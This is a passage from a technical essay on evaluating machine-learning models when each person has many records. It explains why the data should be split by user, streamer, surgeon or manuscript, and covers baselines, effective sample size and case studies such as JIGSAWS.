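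3. A random split leaves this mixture on both sides, so the theory still applies.
4. A split by person puts some clusters in the training set and others in the test set. The two sets now have different distributions, and the theory no longer applies.
5. The training set also lacks whatever the held-out people would have shown about the link between features and disease. The model may underfit, meaning that it learns too little of that link, and then its error on the held-out people will be too high.

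If so, the two scores could differ because the subject-wise score is too pessimistic, even if the record-wise score is accurate. As evidence, Little used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. Each person's values for the feature he examined had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's. Yet successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, which he took as a sign that the records were independent.

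That correlation test can't detect the fixed traits that matter here, such as a logo. It measures whether one value above a person's own average tends to follow another. A logo never departs from the streamer's average, so it adds nothing to the correlation even though it identifies the streamer perfectly.

The larger problem is the second step, which assumes that every record, including future ones, comes from the same set of people. If so, Little is right that a random split works and a split by person does not. But the mixture has no cluster for a new patient. When a model will diagnose new patients, we should treat sampling as drawing people, each with a whole set of records. If the people in the study are a random sample of the population, then the people in the training and test sets and future patients all come from the same distribution. Saeb and colleagues make this point in their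 reply.

Varoquaux puts both cases into one formula, y = f(X, Z) + e, where y is the label, X the data, Z the person's identity and e noise. If the model will be used on new people, the error to estimate is an average over possible values of Z, and each person's records must stay on one side of the split. If the model will predict future labels for a known person, Z is given, and that person should have records on both sides.

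Saeb's team conceded little and said that, with a small group and a record-wise split, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They ended by asking to bet against the shares of any start-up that tested its diagnostic models this way.

### Where the objection holds for streamers

The part of Little's argument about underfitting still holds after the reply. A model trained on few streamers may do badly on new ones because it has seen too little variety. If the only section D player who favours sniper rifles is in the test set, the training set has no example of such a player. In the activity data, the subject-wise error fell by two thirds as the number of people rose from two to 30, so much of the original error came from having too few people. Zhang and Wang had only about 214 players to train on, and their training was unstable. In *Detecting the impact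 of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) found some underfitting in Parkinson's data too, but concluded that it could not explain the whole gap.

A model's user-disjoint score is still valid for scouting even when the model underfits. If a model trained on 214 players can't rate new ones, a scout who used it would get the same poor results. But a low score doesn't mean that every model would fail, since the same network might do better after training on 20,000 players.

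The assumption of identical distributions can also fail because of who is in the data. Belova and colleagues tracked a disproportionate number of Section A players, who make up only 25% of the leaderboard, and the people they hoped to scout had no league profile at all. A user-disjoint test on ranked players shows how a model does on other ranked players, who may stream more professionally than unranked ones. Changing the split can't fix this; that would require a test on unranked streamers whose skill was measured in another way.

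Scouting also affects how to average the results. Baygin and colleagues distinguish an average over all records, which gives more weight to people with more records, from one that weights each person equally. The equal average, which Belova and colleagues used, fits scouting better because a scout judges players. The choice can change the result considerably. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) used wrist movements to tell 23 patients from 32 healthy people. The AUC was 0.830 when each stretch of recording counted separately and 0.928 when each person counted once.

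Alve's work also shows that testing on new people requires many people. In a second data set, 38 students supplied 1,938 stretches of phone data, but only seven of the students had the condition to be detected. The AUC was 0.636, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17). A test on new streamers likewise needs many streamers, even if there are already many clips.

### Testing a model on streamers it knows

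A model that follows known streamers needs a split by date, with earlier videos for training and later ones for testing. A random split is wrong here too, as Saeb's team pointed out in their reply, because it lets the model use a person's future to predict their past. If a player reached section A in March, a random split could put an April clip with the label "A" in the training set and a March clip in the test set, even though in real use the April clip wouldn't exist when the model labeled the March one.

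The test should use a baseline that repeats each streamer's last known label, because the majority-class baseline is too weak. If 88 of 100 streamers are in the same section next month as they are now, repeating the old label is right 88% of the time, so a model with 88% accuracy may have learned nothing about play. The 12 streamers who moved are the informative ones. The researchers should report how many of those moves the model predicted and, separately, how many moves it wrongly predicted for streamers who stayed.

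Sometimes recognising the streamer is the whole task, for example when a league wants to know whether someone else is playing on a member's account. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the UCR archive of 128 data sets, the standard test for time-series classifiers, separates this task from recognising a class. To test whether a model can recognise a class in new subjects, the split must keep all of each subject's records on the same side, whereas a test of whether it can re-identify a known subject must use new recordings of that subject.

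One set of muscle recordings in the archive breaks both rules. It covers five people making six kinds of hand grasp. One version of the data is labelled by grasp, but all five people are in both the training and test sets, so it can't show whether a model recognises a new person's grasps. Another version is labelled by person, but each person took part in only one session, and shuffling put repetitions from that session in both sets. A model could score well by recognising something specific to the session, such as how the sensors sat on the arm that day. A test of whether a model can recognise streamers has the same weakness if each streamer's training and test clips come from the same broadcast.

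The archive also shows how easily one task can turn into the other. Three of its data sets come from an experiment on whether vital signs such as airway pressure reveal internal bleeding in pigs, but the archive labels each recording by which of 52 pigs produced it. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can re-identify individual pigs, but not that it can detect bleeding.

Swelam and colleagues found that 24 data sets broke one of the two rules and another 17 had identical series in the training and test sets. The documentation for 65 more lacked the detail needed to tell, so the total of 41 is a minimum.

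### How often researchers ignore grouping

Reviews in three fields counted how researchers had split data with several records per person or object.

| Field | Studies | Kept groups together | Split single records | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from phones and wearables | 62 | 34 | 28 | excluded |
| Surgical images and video | 188 | 109 | 56 | 23 |
| Photographs of waste | 30 | 0 | 20 | 9 |

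The first row is from Saeb and colleagues. Among the papers that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with record-wise splits and 13.0% with subject-wise splits. These papers covered different diseases and sensors, so the split may not account for the whole difference. Papers of both kinds were cited about equally often, which suggests that readers did not discount the record-wise results. The surgical figures come from *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, a systematic review, and show that the problem also occurs in video. In 56 studies, frames from one patient's operation could be in both the training and test sets.

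*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (Jahan, Esha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 30 waste studies. None of them split the photographs by object, although a sorting machine will hardly ever handle the same bottle twice. The one paper not counted in the row's last three columns used a test set from a different day.

To measure the effect, Jahan and colleagues took 4,160 photographs of 172 objects. A random split put 155 objects in both the training and test sets. Three networks pretrained on a large general image collection scored 100% on this split and 98% to 99% on new objects. Two networks without pretraining scored 97% and 98% on the random split but only 81% and 80% on new objects. The random split made weak models look nearly as good as strong ones. Jahan and colleagues say that such scores remain valid for objects the model has seen, but answer "a different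 and easier question".

### Choosing what to hold out

A platform that uses the same tool to rate newcomers and to follow established players needs both a test on unseen streamers and a test on streamers who appear in the training data. Baygin and colleagues advise against averaging such scores because the scores measure performance on different populations.

| Intended use | What to hold out | What the score then means |
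|---|---|---|
| Scout unknown players | All videos of each test streamer | Performance on new streamers from the same population |
| Follow known players whose rank can change | Each streamer's later videos | Performance on these streamers' future videos; compare it with repeating the last known rank |
| Rate players from another league or site | All videos from that league or site | Performance in that new setting; with only one or two settings, a rough guide to others |
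| Check which known player is playing | Later broadcasts by the same streamers | Ability to recognise these streamers, not to judge skill |
| Finish labelling an existing archive whose labels vary from clip to clip | Single videos at random | Performance on the remaining clips by the same streamers from the same period |

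## Building a user-disjoint split

A random split of the videos almost never provides the test on unseen streamers that scouting calls for, even by accident.

### How much overlap a random split leaves

Suppose every user has six videos, and each video goes into the training set with probability 0.8, independently of the others. For any one test video, the chance that none of the same user's other five videos is in the training set is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. The chance that the model has trained on at least one of them is therefore

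1 − 0.2^5 = 0.99968, or about 99.97%.

The cleaned Counter-Strike data come close to this case, with 1,620 clips from 268 players. If a random tenth of the clips becomes the test set, it has 162 clips, and the expected number from players absent from the training set is 0.05. So a team can't fix a random split by deleting the test clips of players who are also in the training set, because there would probably be none left.

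The calculation assumes independent assignment and equal numbers of videos. Independence hardly matters here. If a team puts exactly 80% of the 1,620 clips in training, the assignments become slightly dependent, and the chance of no match falls from 0.032% to 0.031%. Unequal counts matter more. A user with only one video can't overlap at all, while a test video by a user with two has an 80% chance of a match, and one by a user with three has a 96% chance. If user u has n_u of the N videos, the expected share of test videos with a match in training is

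(1/N) × Σ n_u (1 − 0.2^(n_u − 1)).

If half the players had one clip and the other half had eleven, the average would still be six. The share would fall to about 92%, so the model would still be tested mostly on familiar players.

### From accounts to people

The split has to separate people, but data sets usually list accounts, and one streamer may have a main channel, a second channel for highlights and an abandoned one under an old name. The team first works out who is behind each account, using links between profile pages, shared names and league records. In the Counter-Strike data, each league profile links to a Twitch channel, which identifies the streamer in most cases, though one person could still have two profiles.

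The same person can also appear on someone else's channel. Fans re-upload streams and cut them into compilations, and streamers play together or broadcast their reactions to each other's videos. A perceptual fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture or sound, finds copies because it stays almost the same after re-encoding. Comparing files byte by byte misses most copies because re-encoding changes the bytes.

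Users who appear in a video together belong in one group, as do users linked indirectly through others. If Ann has streamed with Ben, and Ben with Carl, all three must go into the same set even if Ann and Carl have never streamed together. In a close-knit community, these links can put most of the data in a single group, leaving too little to split. The team can then drop the joint videos and keep the people separate. If it is unclear whether two accounts belong to the same person, merging them is safer, because a missed merge can put one person's label on both sides of the split, while an unnecessary merge only makes a group a little larger.

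### Assigning whole users to sets

Each whole group now goes into the training, validation or test set. Ideally the three sets have a similar mix of labels and sensible numbers of users and videos, but the sizes of the groups can make this difficult. When these aims conflict, Baygin and colleagues prioritize keeping groups whole over balancing the classes.

The documentation for scikit-learn, a free Python library, describes a tool for this step called StratifiedGroupKFold. It splits the data into parts called folds, five by default, and keeps the percentage of each class as even as possible across them without dividing a group. Each group is in the test fold exactly once, so there must be at least as many groups as folds. The documentation also describes GroupKFold, which is designed to put about the same number of groups in each fold but does not balance the labels. With ten folds, a team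 can use one for testing, one for validation and eight for training, for roughly the usual 80/10/10 split.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
# Group everything that belongs together
link videos that come from the same account
link accounts that belong to the same person
link near-identical videos, whichever account they are on
link each joint stream to the videos of everyone in it
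group[v] = all videos connected to v, directly or through others

# Assign whole groups, balancing labels
splitter = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=10, shuffle=True, random_state=1)
folds = the ten test parts from splitter.split(videos, labels, group)
test = folds[0];  validation = folds[1];  training = folds[2] to folds[9]

# Check every pair of sets
for (S, T) in (training, validation), (training, test), (validation, test):
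    require: S and T have no group in common
    require: no video in S is a near copy of a video in T
for each set: print number of users, videos, and users per label

# Freeze
save (video, group, set) for every video, and publish the file
```

The splitter balances percentages of videos, not of users. Two folds could both have 56% of their videos from section A, even if those videos came from ten users in one fold and only three in the other. A test on new users has to include enough of them. If every user has a single label, the team can instead make a table with one row per user, split it with an ordinary label-balanced splitter, and then attach the videos. This is simple, but the number of videos per fold will vary more. To reduce that variation, the team can generate several hundred splits and keep the one with the closest video counts, provided that it chooses before training any model.

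The splitter can shuffle only groups with similar label distributions, and it does no global shuffle, according to scikit-learn's documentation. Two random seeds may therefore give very similar test sets, so a team that wants several different splits should compare the lists of test users.

### Checking the split and freezing it

A published check can be very short. *Controlla* (2026) reports how many identities are shared by each pair of the training, validation and test sets in AffectHuman-43K, a data set in which each example belongs to a reference identity. It also reports the number of near-duplicates across sets. All of these counts are zero.

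A count of identities shared between the training and test sets mostly confirms that the assignment script worked. The count would be zero even if one streamer had two identity codes, one in each set. The search for near-duplicates doesn't depend on identity codes, so it can reveal such a mistake if the streamer's two accounts share footage. If they don't, the team can find the training user whose face, voice or overlay most resembles each test user's, and inspect the closest pairs by eye.

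The team should then save the list of videos, groups and sets before it trains the first model. Publishing the list is better than publishing only the random seed, since another version of the software may produce a different split from the same seed. If streams vanish from the platform, later researchers can also use the list to report exactly which test videos they still had. If someone later finds that a test account belongs to a training user, the team needs to correct the list, give it a new version number, and rerun every model it compares. New videos by a test user can join the test set or stay out of the data, but they can't go into training.

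### Why validation users must be new as well

Researchers use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and to decide when to stop training. Suppose the test users are new but the training and validation sets share users. As the model learns the shared users' logos, its validation score keeps rising, even if its performance on new users has begun to fall. The team then keeps a version that has memorised more than an earlier one and works less well on new users. The test score is still a fair estimate of how that version performs on new users, but the team may have discarded a better one.

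Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026) used a split of this kind in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* to test a method that adjusts a trained model to unlabelled data while the model is in use. Their five data sets covered wildlife camera images, body sensor recordings and social media posts. In each, they held out the people or camera locations with the longest streams for testing, then divided the remaining samples at random, nominally 90% for training and 10% for validation. They note that the same identities may appear in both the training and validation sets. They used validation accuracy to choose among three learning rates and to decide when to save the model.

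The overlap between the two sets depends on the number of samples per person. One data set, of movement recordings, has about 89,000 samples from 18 people outside the test set, or roughly 5,000 each, so all 18 are almost certain to be in both sets. The social media data have only about 2.3 posts per user, so many users must have a single post and can't be in both.

This probably does little harm to Kim and colleagues' main finding, because they compare ways of adapting the same trained models and the test identities are new. In most of their data, one person also has many different labels, such as walking and lying down. The risk would be greater for a skill model. With one label per player, a version that has memorised every training player can score close to 100% on a validation set of the same players, and the team would choose it.

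Baygin and colleagues warn about exactly this combination of a grouped test and an ungrouped validation set. Their remedy is to apply the same condition at both levels. If G(S) is the set of users in S, a three-way split needs

G(training) ∩ G(validation) = G(training) ∩ G(test) = G(validation) ∩ G(test) = ∅.

The condition also covers everything else that the team estimates from data:

| What the team sets | Users whose videos it may use |
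|---|---|
| Scaling of the inputs, treatment of missing values, class weights | Training users |
| Every trained component, including any helper model | Training users |
| Learning rate, stopping point, choice between models | Validation users |
| Cut-off that turns a score into "expert" or "novice" | Validation users |
| Reported result | Test users, once the rest is fixed |

Scaling usually means subtracting a feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the team computes these from all the videos, the test users influence the values the model trains on. The effect may be small in a large, uniform data set, but Baygin and colleagues caution that it can matter when the sets are small or differ from each other.

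Selecting features using the labels is far more dangerous. In one of their constructed examples, 60 cases have random labels and 10,000 random features, so there is nothing to learn. Selecting the best features using all 60 labels before cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Selecting them separately within each training set lowers the accuracy to 51.7%.

A cut-off chosen on familiar users can also fail because a model may give extreme scores to users in its training data and middling scores to everyone else. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 might separate familiar experts from familiar novices perfectly, while most new players, including experts, score between 0.3 and 0.5 and are labelled novices.

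Helper models are easy to overlook when splitting data by user, because a team often trains them earlier and stores only their output. For example, the Counter-Strike study trained its chat model on a split by message. Warm-up tasks that use the skill labels also need to follow the user split. A general image network is less of a concern if it was trained without these labels, since it can't have learned which player is an expert.

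*Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the flight of small drones, notes that repeated selection on the same validation data further inflates performance estimates. This is a problem even when the validation users don't appear in training. After a hundred comparisons on the same 27 players, the winning model may simply suit those 27. The test users should therefore play no part in any choice.

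### What two livestream data sets hold out

Two data sets from 2026 show why the choice of grouping key matters. *InteracVid* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 454,000 clips from about 59,000 YouTube livestreams, including some game streams. Each clip shows a streamer's response to a viewer's message, real or reconstructed, and is meant for training models to generate such responses as video with sound. The test set has 100 clips. If a channel has a clip in the test set, the team excludes all its other clips from the training and validation sets, because one channel yields many clips with the same person, background, microphone and verbal habits, which a model could reproduce from memory.

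The team describes the test set as disjoint by channel and by streamer, but the detailed rule separates clips only by channel. It fully separates streamers only if no one in the data appears on two channels. Before splitting, the team also removed near-identical clips within each channel, but this would not catch a fan's copy on another channel. The rule applies only to the test set, so on its own it doesn't stop training and validation from sharing channels. The released data include a channel identifier for each clip, so other researchers can check the overlap or build a stricter split.

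The other data set, GPUB, comes from shopping streams. In *Grounded Product Understanding in Livestream Videos*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask models to identify which item of clothing a host is presenting and to find the moments that describe it. They group excerpts that share a source livestream or a target product, and keep each group in one split.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
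| Excerpts | 6,145 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Source livestreams | 2,311 | 239 | 1,798 |
| Target products | 2,693 | 214 | 1,641 |

No livestream or product appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, but a host can. If a host sells a coat on Monday and a dress on Tuesday, the two livestreams can end up in different sets. For privacy, the team blurred faces, removed the sound, masked nicknames and account names, and replaced the livestream identifiers. These steps remove many identity cues but leave others, such as the room and the host's turns of phrase in the transcript. They also make it harder for outsiders to find out which livestreams share a host.

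This is a modest weakness for GPUB's own task, because the products in the test set are new and, as in lipreading, recognising the person doesn't give the answer, though familiarity may help. The same split wouldn't suit a task that predicts something fixed about the host, such as sales skill. Grouping by channel can still leave overlap between the training and test sets. For example, the same advertiser can appear on many channels.

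### One dominant user, or a class with few users

If one of 100 users has 600 videos and the others have six each, that user supplies about half the data, and no grouped splitter can make five equal folds. An average over test videos will mostly describe how the model does on that user if they are in the test set, and the model may learn mainly what that user does if they are in the training set.

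The simplest remedy is to cap the number of videos from this user. Keeping 12 at random reduces the user's share to 12 of 606, or 2%. This loses little, since the other 588 videos add no new people. A team that wants to keep all the videos can give each user equal weight in training and in the score. It can also always assign the dominant user to the training set, as long as it reports this, because the test result then covers only the other users.

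Putting the heaviest users in the test set leaves less data for training. Kim and colleagues did so because their method needs long streams to adapt to. In one collection of wildlife pictures, the 15 test cameras out of 65 took 88% of the pictures, which left 12% for training and validation. The test cameras were also chosen for their long streams, and cameras with short streams may behave differently.

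A class with few users is hard to test even in a large data set. If section D has eight players and a tenth of all players are drawn at random for testing, the chance of drawing no section D player is about 0.9^8, or 43%. Balancing the labels can ensure that the test set includes one section D player, but recall for that section then depends on a single person.

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the danger with a constructed set of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. Across 20 random test sets of 18 cases, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%. A test set that reached 94.4% had only one positive case.

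A class can appear in every fold only if it has at least as many users as there are folds, however many videos those users have. Eight D players can be spread over five folds, with one or two in each, so that each player is tested once. With two D players, one can be in training and the other in the test set, but the team learns very little about section D from one test player. With only one, the team can't train and test on the class with different people. It can then merge classes, as the first Counter-Strike study did when it compared section A with everyone else, or recruit more players.

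### Repeated splits and leave-one-user-out

An 80/10/10 split of 268 players leaves about 27 for testing, and another draw might contain easier players. Repeating the whole procedure with different test users shows how much the score depends on the draw. Every repetition has to be user-disjoint, because the average of a hundred video-based splits, though very stable, only measures performance on familiar players.

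The spread between repetitions isn't a confidence interval, because every repetition uses the same 268 players. Alve points to work by Nadeau and Bengio showing that the usual estimate of uncertainty is too small when folds share training data. The team also has to choose its settings from scratch in each repetition. Otherwise, it may use a player's data to choose the learning rate in one split, then treat that player as unseen in the next split's test set.

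Nested cross-validation with K_o outer folds for testing, K_i inner folds for validation and c candidate settings requires K_o × (K_i × c + 1) training runs. For example, five outer folds, three inner folds and three learning rates require 50 runs. For large video models, Baygin and colleagues accept a single grouped three-way split as a reasonable compromise, with the model trained from a few random starting points.

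Leave-one-user-out is the extreme case, in which each user in turn is the whole test set. It suits small studies with models that train quickly, because each run trains on all but one of the users, but every user requires a separate run. A study of 20 people needs 20 training runs, plus any used to choose settings. The 268 Counter-Strike players would need 268 runs. At three hours each, these would take more than a month of computing, compared with 15 hours for five folds.

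The method also gives a separate result for each person, showing differences that an overall score can hide. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, with 30 people and 20 recordings each, overall accuracy is 71%, but accuracy for individual people ranges from 50% to 95%. Splitting the same recordings at random gives an overall accuracy of 97%.

When each user has one label, a leave-one-user-out test set contains no expert-novice pairs, so the team can't compute AUC until it pools the predictions for all users. The pooled scores may not be on the same scale, because each user's predictions come from a different model.

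The majority-class baseline can also go wrong. With 20 experts and 20 novices, holding out one expert leaves 19 experts and 20 novices, so the most common training label is "novice". Holding out a novice makes it "expert". The baseline is then wrong for all 40 people, and a model that guesses at random looks much better by comparison. A fair baseline predicts the same label for everyone, which is right for half of them.

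## Reading the difference between the two scores

A model may score higher on a video-based split than on a user-disjoint split because it recognises users, but other differences between the splits may also affect the scores. The test sets contain different people, often with a different mix of labels, and the user-disjoint training set contains fewer people. A fair comparison keeps everything else the same, including the model, the number of training videos and the number of settings the team tries. The team should also repeat both splits several times.

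### A baseline for each test set

The majority-class baseline for each test set follows from its mix of labels. Suppose the most common class makes up a share p of a test set. A rule that always gives this class has precision p and recall 1 for it, so its F1 for the class is 2p/(1 + p). For every other class its F1 is 0. The average in proportion to class size is then

weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p).

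In the Counter-Strike study, section A players supplied 64% of the clips in the user-disjoint test set. They supplied 56% of all the clips, so a random tenth of the clips should include close to 56% from them.

| | Video-based split | User-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips from section A | 56% | 64% |
| Weighted F1 of always answering "A" | 0.402 | 0.500 |
| Weighted F1 of the network | 0.825 | 0.487 |
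| Network minus baseline | +0.423 | −0.013 |

Zhang and Wang give a single baseline of 0.500, which is right for the user-disjoint split but too high for the video-based one. The raw scores differ by 0.338, but the difference is 0.436 when each score is compared with its own baseline.

A baseline's score can change much more than this between splits. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) tested models that assign one of thousands of commodity codes to each line of a purchase record. On Californian government purchases, a baseline that always predicted the most common training code was right for 3.7% of test lines under a random split and 0.1% when Gupta held out whole suppliers.

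### Why the number of users sets the precision

The user-disjoint test set on Twitch had about 27 players with six clips each, or 162 clips. Suppose a model labels 61% of them correctly. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 7.5 points for 162 cases. But clips by one player aren't independent. If the model gets either all of a player's clips right or all of them wrong, the other five clips add nothing to the first. There are then only 27 independent cases, and the margin is about 18 points.

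Most models fall between these extremes. Baygin and colleagues' formula for the effective number of records covers them too, if ρ stands for the correlation between the model's errors on two videos by the same user. Survey statisticians call its denominator the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m videos per user, the margin grows by a factor of √D.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of clips | 95% margin |
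|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 162 | 7.5 points |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 65 | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 41 | 15 points |
| 1 | 6.0 | 27 | 18 points |

A team can estimate ρ from its own results. For two randomly chosen test clips by the same player, the chance that the model is right on both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. If its accuracy is 61% and it is right on both clips in 51.5% of such pairs, ρ is 0.6.

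Unequal numbers of clips per user reduce the effective sample size further. When errors are fully shared within each user, the effective sample size is (Σn_u)²/Σn_u², where n_u is the number of clips by user u. If half the 27 players had one clip and the other half eleven, it would be about 16, and the margin of error would be 24 points. Weighting can also reduce the effective sample size. When Gupta weighted Californian purchases by their value, a test set of more than 60,000 lines had an effective size of 19.9, because a few huge contracts dominated it.

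Adding clips by the same players therefore barely improves precision. With fully shared errors, a team would need about 366 test players to reduce the margin to five points. The cleaned Twitch data include only 268 players, but testing each of them once across ten user-disjoint folds would reduce the margin to roughly six points.

The 34-point gap on Twitch is too large to be explained by which 27 players were in the test set. A random tenth of the clips comes from about 126 different players, so the video-based score is more precise than the user-disjoint one. If we treat F1 roughly like an accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. With a margin that wide, we can't tell from these data whether the network does slightly better or slightly worse than a constant answer on new players.

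### Resampling users

For F1 and AUC there is no such simple margin, but a team can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results it already has. The draw has to be of users:

1. Draw 27 users at random from the 27 test users, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the videos of each user drawn, counting a user drawn twice twice, and compute the score.
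3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Drawing single videos would treat six clips by one player as six independent cases again and make the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap also works for the difference in scores between two splits, provided that every video is in a test set once under each split. The team draws users as before and computes both scores on each draw. A user who is hard to rate lowers both scores, so much of the variation between users cancels out in the difference.

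### Eight surgeons with one label each

The longest-running comparison of this kind uses JIGSAWS, a public data set from Johns Hopkins University. Eight surgeons used a surgical robot to practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing on a bench-top model, up to five times each. The usual labels are novice (under 10 hours of robotic experience), intermediate (10 to 100) and expert (over 100). Each surgeon therefore has one label, like each streamer in the Twitch data.

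The data set comes with two standard splits. The trial split has five folds, each containing one attempt by every surgeon, so all eight surgeons are always in the training data. The surgeon split has eight folds, each holding out all attempts by one surgeon.

Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, reported that accuracy on suturing fell by 16%, from 85.7% on the trial split to 72.1% on the surgeon split. This is a relative fall, equal to 13.6 percentage points, and the comparison is between the best model on one split and a different model on the other. They used the recorded movements of the robot's arms instead of video, and divided the surgeons into two groups by rating scores.

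| Model | Trial split | Surgeon split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.7% | 70.5% | −15.2 points |
| Support vector machine | 58.7% | 72.1% | +13.4 points |

One model got worse on new surgeons, but the other improved by nearly as much, and recognising surgeons can't explain an improvement on surgeons the model has never seen. In the table these figures come from, the overall accuracy is also higher than both the novice and expert accuracies for three of the four combinations of model and split, which is impossible if all three are shares of correct answers. The 16% is therefore weak evidence for identity confounding.

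Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on video alone that scored between 95.1% and 100% on the trial split. They did not report an accuracy for the surgeon split because they considered the data too limited for a meaningful one. JIGSAWS has only two experts and two intermediates, so when one expert is in the test set, the model has only the other expert to learn from. For knot tying, they published the counts of right and wrong answers from one run, in which the network recognised most of the novices' attempts but did poorly on those of the intermediates and experts.

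Another of their experiments shows that including a surgeon in the training videos doesn't guarantee a high score on that surgeon's other attempts. Without pretraining on a large collection of videos of human actions, the network fitted the training videos perfectly but scored 41% on knot tying under the trial split, less than the 44% it would have scored by always answering "novice". It didn't learn features that carried over from the surgeons' training videos to their other attempts.

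### A perfect score and 96.90%

In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of a new video model on both splits. All twelve scored 100% on all three tasks under the trial split. The researchers don't present this as a success, noting that a model can solve the trial split by "surgeon re-identification followed by a table lookup". They base their claims about new surgeons on the surgeon split alone, where their best version averaged 96.90%, with 96.2% on suturing, 97.3% on knot tying and 97.2% on needle passing.

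For this version, the gap between the splits is only about three points. If the figure holds up, the model can judge surgeons it has never seen, and its perfect trial-split score doesn't prove that it relied on recognizing the surgeons. Other versions with the same perfect score fell to 75.0% on new surgeons, so the trial split could not distinguish a model that lost three points from one that lost 25.

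The 96.90% is probably too high. Rezaei and colleagues chose the best of twelve versions using results from the test surgeons, without an inner validation round, and they call the figure an upper estimate. They also trained with only one random seed. The settings differed between the splits too, with the classifier summarising its training data with 15 reference points under the surgeon split and two under the trial split.

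The weaker versions' scores show that a test on eight surgeons can settle little. Most of these versions scored exactly 75.0% or 87.5%, which are 6/8 and 7/8. For suturing, these can't be shares of the 78 videos, since 75% of 78 is 58.5. An average over surgeons would give these scores if the model got every video by six or seven surgeons right and every video by the rest wrong. If so, the gain from 87.5% to about 97% is smaller than the 12.5 points that one surgeon contributes. The 78 videos also show only 39 attempts, each filmed from two camera views.

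Even a perfect result on eight surgeons would leave wide uncertainty. A method that classifies 63% of all surgeons correctly would get all eight right about once in 40 tries, so a 95% interval reaches down to 63%. The uncertainty is greater for experts because JIGSAWS has only two, and a method that classifies only half of all experts correctly would get both right a quarter of the time.

The 96.90% also can't be compared very confidently with earlier work. Rezaei and colleagues list accuracies between 86% and 100% under the surgeon split for Funke and colleagues' 2019 paper, but that paper does not report them, and the one run it published shows a model performing poorly.

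### When the score changes its meaning

Other studies of JIGSAWS predict a rating for each attempt, which is the sum of six scores for different aspects of technique. A surgeon's rating varies from one attempt to the next, so recognising the surgeon gives only a rough prediction. *Surgical Skill Assessment via Video Semantic Aggregation* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compiles published results for many such models and adds results for its own, ViSA. Each result is a rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over the three tasks.

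| Model | Trial split | Surgeon split |
|---|---|---|
| ViSA | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| C3D-SVR | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| DCT-DFT-ApEn | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The gap depends heavily on the model. C3D-SVR ranks just above DCT-DFT-ApEn on the trial split and far below it on the surgeon split. On individual tasks the gap sometimes reverses. For example, one model's correlation on needle passing rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on new surgeons.

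Part of the gap may come from how the score is computed. Li and colleagues average the correlations computed within each fold. A fold of the trial split contains one attempt by each surgeon, so a model does well if it ranks the surgeons correctly. In the surgeon split, a fold contains up to five attempts by one surgeon, and the model has to rank that person's attempts. This is a different and probably harder task, and a correlation over five points is very noisy. Pooling all the predictions before computing the correlation would make the two splits more comparable, though the predictions would come from different models.

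### A larger comparison: 171 manuscripts

Medieval manuscripts pose the same problem as streamers, with far more groups than JIGSAWS. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, trained a network to sort 715 pages from 171 Hebrew manuscripts into 14 types of script. Pages of one manuscript share their parchment, their scribe's hand and the conditions of photography. In 161 of the 171 manuscripts, the expert also gave every page the same script assessment.

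The researchers split the data into five folds, once by page and once by manuscript. Under both splits, every page was in the test set exactly once, and the network trained for ten rounds with the same settings. It classified 97% of pages correctly under the page split and 54% under the manuscript split. The difference was 43 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 36 to 50 based on a bootstrap over manuscripts.

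The data set also has an official test set of 41 manuscripts that don't appear in the official training set. A network trained on that training set scored 39% on these manuscripts, compared with 97% on unseen pages of the manuscripts it had trained on. The networks from the five-fold manuscript split scored 58% on the same 41, so the manuscripts' difficulty alone doesn't explain the 39%. Those networks had trained on about 570 pages, including pages from other manuscripts in the group of 41, while the official training set has 400 pages and none from the group. The score on unseen manuscripts therefore depends a good deal on what is in the training set. Naryzhnyi and colleagues think that even 54% is probably optimistic for entirely new material.

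The gap stayed between 39 and 46 points when the comparison was repeated with a smaller network, with images reduced to black ink on a white background, and without the parts of pages that have no writing. Given only a patch of a page with no writing, the network classified the script correctly 73% of the time if it had trained on other pages of that manuscript, and 25% of the time if it hadn't. Such a patch contains no script to classify, so most of that advantage must come from recognising the manuscript.

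The network's confidence was also less reliable on new manuscripts. On pages of familiar manuscripts, its average confidence was 92%, slightly below its accuracy. On new manuscripts, its average confidence was 70%, but only 54% of its answers were right. A scout who relied on such a figure would be too sure of the model's judgements about unknown players.

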